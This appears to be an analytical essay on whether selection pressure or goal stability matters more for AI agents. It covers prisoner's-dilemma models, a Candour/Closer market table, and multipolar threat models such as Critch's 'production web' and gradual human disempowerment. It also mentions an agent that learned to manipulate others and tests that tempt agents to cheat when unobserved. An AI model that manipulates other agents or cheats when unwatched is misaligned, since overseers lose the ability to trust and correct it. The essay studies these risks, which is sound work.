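The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Suppose 99 percent of agents in a population always cooperate and 1 percent always defect. They meet at random and leave copies in proportion to what they earn. At first, cooperators earn 2.97 on average and defectors earn 4.96. Defectors pass half of the population in the ninth generation and reach 97 percent in the twelfth. By then almost everyone earns about 1 instead of 3.

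Perfect reflective stability in every cooperator would change none of these numbers.

Now suppose each pair plays ten rounds, and the unconditional cooperators are replaced with conditional ones, which cooperate first and then copy their partner's last move. Two conditional cooperators earn 30 each. When a defector meets a conditional cooperator, the defector earns 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine) and the conditional cooperator earns 9. Two defectors earn 10 each. When conditional cooperators are 99 percent of the population, they average 29.79 and defectors average 13.96, so the defectors' share halves in one generation. The conditional cooperators' share grows whenever it is above one seventeenth of the population.

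If everyone knows that the tenth round is the last, an agent can do better than conditional cooperators by copying its partner for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth. It earns 32 against a conditional cooperator, while conditional cooperators earn 30 from each other. An agent can't do this if nobody knows when the game will end. If every round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, games last ten rounds on average and the payoffs in the previous paragraph stay the same.

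Even then, conditional cooperation isn't strictly an evolutionarily stable strategy. Unconditional cooperators among conditional ones earn exactly the same payoff, so they can become more common by chance. Once they exceed about 44 percent of the population, a few defectors can exploit them and spread.

Reflective stability concerns what an agent would choose for itself, while evolutionary stability concerns whether agents like it keep their numbers when newcomers arrive. Unconditional cooperators can be reflectively stable without being evolutionarily stable. Always defecting is evolutionarily stable in the one-round game, but a defector can still have a reason to change itself. Suppose it meets a partner that can read its code and will cooperate only with agents certain to cooperate back. The defector earns 1 as it is and would earn 3 if it rewrote itself to cooperate.

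### One agent or many, stable or drifting

How much goal stability matters depends on whether one agent dominates and on how often successors lose the original aim. We can compare Candour over twenty releases as a dominant agent and as a competitor. If its goals are stable, every successor keeps its aim in both cases. If they drift, a dominant Candour has a 1 percent chance of losing its aim at each release, and because it has only one current version, a single loss changes everything it does. A competing Candour starts with half the market, and drift turns 1 percent of its copies into Closers at each release.

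| Candour's situation | Stable goals | Drifting goals |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant agent | Keeps its aim for certain | 82% chance of keeping its aim |
| Many competitors, all growing equally fast | 50% of the market | 41% of the market |
| Many competitors, Closer growing faster | 3.4% of the market | 2.7% of the market |

If one agent is dominant, its goal stability determines the outcome. A stable agent keeps whatever aim it had when it became dominant, including any mistakes in it. If the aim drifts, everything is at risk, because no competitor with the original aim is left to replace the agent. This is the situation Fallenstein and Soares had in mind, and their research priorities make sense for it.

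Goal stability helps a good deal when many agents compete and their values don't affect growth. Candour keeps half the market if its copies are faithful and loses almost a fifth of that share if they aren't, and the gap keeps widening with further releases.

When Closer grows faster, goal stability hardly affects Candour's market share. Perfect preservation leaves Candour with 3.4 percent of the market instead of 2.7 percent. About 9 percent of Candour's successors would have to lose their aim at each release for drift to reduce its share as much as competition does at the start of the contest.

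A dominant agent may not escape competition entirely. It would probably run many copies of itself and have to decide which got the most computing power. If some copies' values had drifted, and it favoured the copies that reported the best results, it would be selecting among them as shops select among sales agents. An agent with perfectly stable copies wouldn't have this problem, because they would all have the same values.

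### Processes that outlast their participants

Some critics think that a single agent is the wrong place to look for the danger. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. In one, automated companies trade with each other until they form a "production web" that no longer needs anything from outside companies. The web gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

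A robust agent-agnostic process carries on in much the same way whichever agents fill its roles. Critch gives wars and economies as obvious examples. If Closer's makers went bankrupt, shops would still pay for whichever agent sold the most, and some other company would supply it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote in a comment, posted as tkgilbert, that such outcomes are better explained by roles, like those of producer and consumer, than by particular agents. He would look at whether a market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before looking at what any one firm might do.

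One reader of the production web story asked where in it a firm with a well-aligned AI ever acts against its shareholders. Such a firm would be fully automated, trade with the other firms and produce as efficiently as they do, all in its owners' interest.

The prisoner's dilemma suggests how each AI can serve its owner perfectly while the owners together end up with an outcome none of them wanted. Suppose every firm's owners would prefer a world in which all firms used less water. An owner whose firm cuts back alone loses business and saves hardly any water, so a faithful AI may advise against it. But a capable and loyal AI would also notice the problem, tell its owner, and help negotiate an agreement with the others. Critch's story therefore requires that the owners can't enforce such an agreement. That is a claim about law and politics, and better goal preservation inside each firm wouldn't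 provide the enforcement.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry from markets to culture and government. They argue that these institutions have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's work, thought and cooperation. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes and on soldiers who might refuse orders has to take some account of what they want. As AI takes over the work, institutions would have less reason to respond to people. Losing influence in one area would also make people lose it faster in another, for instance if companies that no longer employed many people used their wealth to shape the law.

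None of this requires an AI to rebel or to change its goals. The process resembles Lo and Zhao's result about repairs, where people lose their influence as AIs stop needing people. The argument is a chain of plausible steps with no measured rates. People would also still have votes and property at the start, and could use both to slow the process. But they would have to act while institutions still responded to them, when each further step would probably look like a modest saving.

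### Dispositions as well as goals

Selection can also change how an agent pursues a goal, even if the goal stays the same. The Cooperative AI Foundation report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *dispositions* for tendencies such as vengefulness, risk-seeking and dishonesty. For example, two agents might both aim to win contracts for their owners, but only one might hold a grudge against a client who once turned it down.

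Hammond and colleagues suggest that the way agents are compared can select for spite. Suppose an agent can either earn 10 while its rival also earns 10, or earn 8 while holding the rival to 4. A developer who keeps the agents that earn the most will keep those that choose the first option, while one who makes agents compete in pairs and keeps the winners will keep those that choose the second, even if both developers gave their agents the same instruction to earn money.

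Competition can also develop agents' abilities. In a simple game of hide and seek, learning agents came to use tools and coordinate in sophisticated ways as each side responded to the other. In another experiment, where agents' interests partly conflicted, one learned to manipulate the others through a shared communication channel.

All of this may fall within research on goal preservation. An agent that regularly gives up its own earnings to hurt a rival values hurting that rival, whatever its written instructions are. Demski and colleagues define tiling for any set of properties, which could include honesty or freedom from spite. But the criticism does apply to anyone who checks only whether the stated objective has survived.

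A stronger objection, from Hammond and colleagues, is that some failures don't show up in any one agent. Aligning each agent with its owner won't prevent conflict if the owners want different things. Errors that are harmless in one agent may compound when many agents rely on each other. In the flash crash of 2010, automated trading programs in the stock market reacted to one another in a feedback loop. Checking that a program still had its original objective would not have revealed this danger.

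Developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, but Hammond and colleagues want them to test agents among varied partners, including hostile ones. They also suggest planting opportunities for bad behaviour, such as a chance to cheat another agent when nobody seems to be watching. They acknowledge that there is little evidence, and the questions they list as largely unanswered include whether training agents on relative performance makes them more prone to conflict and whether any such effect survives later training.

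### Which thing is evolving?

The argument so far has treated AI systems as the things that multiply. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) suggests that the evolving individual could instead be a combination of people and AI. Paul Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, studies how things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit. Animals evolved from single cells in this way, and complex cells from separate microbes. A combination of people and AI counts as an evolving individual only if Lewontin's conditions hold for the combination itself.

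Rainey's most practical example is a business. Companies vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. That could change if a company's routines, knowledge, training methods and decision rules were all stored in a portable AI system. Someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit staff and produce a company much like the original. Markets would then select among whole companies, each made of people and AI. Rainey expects such companies to hire, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

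Franchises already do some of this with manuals and inspections, and people still run them, so the change might be gradual and undramatic. But it would make the goals of any single component less important. A company could keep Candour, with its aim intact, to answer questions about delivery times, and leave the selling to something else. If that made more money, companies organised this way would multiply, and so would Candour's copies, but the copies would have little influence on how customers were treated.

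A partner that helps form a combination needn't end up in charge of it. The complex cell began as an association between two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate, even though they created AI.

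He calls the analysis speculative, and some of the processes he describes would take a very long time. In one, parents pass AI systems on to their children over many generations, whereas developers replace models every few months. Businesses could change much faster, but only if copying an AI system reproduced most of what made a company succeed, and brands, factories and loyal customers are harder to copy than software.

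Rainey's description of today's AI is closer to the single-agent picture. He thinks large language models mostly persist without reproducing, since developers retrain and update them and each version keeps what earlier ones acquired. This kind of change appears in the transmission term of the Price equation, where faithful preservation of goals matters most. Selection between lines of models also continues, because several companies each have their own.

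### Why the single agent still matters

Defenders of research on goal stability can accept nearly all of this and still think the work important. Competition might end early. After five releases, Candour still has 30 percent of the market. If one lineage then gained lasting control, and each had a chance equal to its share, Candour would have a 30 percent chance of winning. Winning would be worth little if Candour's aim then drifted. Selection may have only a few years to act, whereas drift can continue for as long as the winner exists. Drift would also undermine far-sighted agents that copy their rivals' methods in order to pursue their own values later, and an institution that tries to lock values in.

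Critics of the single-agent view usually favour a coalition that changes what competition rewards, but the coalition has to keep its own purpose. The conditional cooperators in the repeated game show why this is difficult. They keep defectors out by retaliating, but when there are no defectors, an agent that has lost the ability to retaliate does just as well, so competition doesn't correct the loss until it has gone too far. A body that inspects AI companies could decay in the same way. After ten quiet years, its members might see little reason to pay for inspections, and a company that then started cheating would meet no resistance.

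Exact copying would prevent this, since a population of conditional cooperators that never produced an unconditional one would stay protected. A coalition that uses AI systems as inspectors therefore needs to know that the inspectors' successors will be equally willing to act. Demski and colleagues' definition of trust is useful here because it can apply between different agents. People can ask whether they would want to modify an inspecting AI if they understood it fully. An AI that is content to let people correct it trusts them in the same sense.

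Competition also can't promote a good value that doesn't pass from one version to the next. Harris's result about locked copies relies on exact copying for the same reason. Suppose reformers succeed and shoppers learn to prefer candid agents, so that Candour and Closer swap growth rates. Copying errors could still undo the gain, as they could when growth favoured the designers' values in the Price equation example. Candid agents would disappear if more than about 15 percent of their successors lost the aim at each release.

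This defence supports studying how values pass from one system to its successor. It gives less support to the particular theorems, which describe agents that decide for themselves whether to change. Developers currently make most of those decisions for their models, and a model with a perfect theory of self-trust could still lose its aims through careless retraining. A developer could estimate the real rate at which models lose their aims by giving each new model and its predecessor the same unfamiliar choices, with cooperative and hostile partners, and recording how often their aims diverged.
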